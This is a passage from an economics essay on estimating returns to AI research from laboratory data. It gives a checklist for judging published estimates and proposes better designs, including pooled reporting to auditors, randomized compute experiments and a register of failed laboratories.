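Fast growth makes some familiar errors negligible. Among listed firms, changing assumed wage growth by one percentage point could move r across 1, but changing research growth at OpenAI from 115% to 114% a year moves r by less than 0.01. Larger errors, such as leaving out computing or using the wrong rate of software progress, still matter, though a laboratory could correct many of them from its own records.

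The population is also small enough that a researcher could identify nearly every laboratory that has trained a large model, including those that later gave up. Nobody can trace every company that left a database of listed firms.

These advantages justify using laboratory data to choose between broad possibilities. An r of 0.2 or 5 for the field would be hard to reconcile with most of the published growth rates, but 0.8 and 1.2 are both easy to defend.

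### Questions to ask of a published estimate

1. Does it measure progress by technical output, or by revenue or valuation?
2. Do the research and the progress belong to the same group? Dividing the whole field's progress by one laboratory's research repeats the mismatch in the Intel calculation.
3. Which laboratories closed, merged or started during the period, and does the total include them?
4. Does the input include experiments and AI labour as well as staff, and does it measure quantities or dollars?
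5. Do the growth rates cover the same years? *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that it compares staff growth since late 2022 with falls in the cost of running models between April 2024 and November 2025.
6. How many independent laboratories are there, and does the margin of error allow for so few?
7. If the estimate divides two growth rates, what evidence is there that both were steady?
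8. Does the forecast hold computing fixed, and does it assume that one laboratory automates its research or that all of them do?

### Designs that would do better

Pooled figures for the whole field would remove most of the problems with market share and spillovers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard measures to officials and outside auditors. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most, including total research spending with a price index that each laboratory constructs for itself, staff numbers by seniority, and separate figures for the computing used to run experiments and to run AI researchers. An auditor could publish the total without revealing any company's share. But a total for the field is a single series, so researchers might need several more years of data to separate λ from β.

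Experiments within a laboratory could produce answers sooner. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. A laboratory might match 20 teams into ten pairs and double the budget of one team in each pair. The lowest possible p-value in a sign-flip test would then be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Varying the number of researchers as well would help estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

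Such an experiment has two main weaknesses. Teams in the same company share discoveries, which hides part of the benefit of a larger budget. And a trial lasting a few months can show how research responds to more input now, but not how quickly ideas become harder to find. To measure that, a laboratory could have the same AI model try to improve the laboratory's training methods from 2023 and from 2026, with the same budget for each. If the model achieves smaller percentage gains on the newer methods, research has become harder. The model must not already know how people improved the older methods, so the test would work best with methods that the laboratory never published.

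Better records of failure would help with both approaches. A register could list every laboratory from the first time it trains a model above a certain size, keep it listed after it closes, and record where its staff and chips go next. It should also cover failed projects at successful laboratories. Whitfill and Wu add up the computing used for each laboratory's known models, and if a laboratory released no major model in a given year, they repeat the previous year's figure. Their data would therefore omit a large abandoned training run, even though it may have cost as much as one that produced a successful model.
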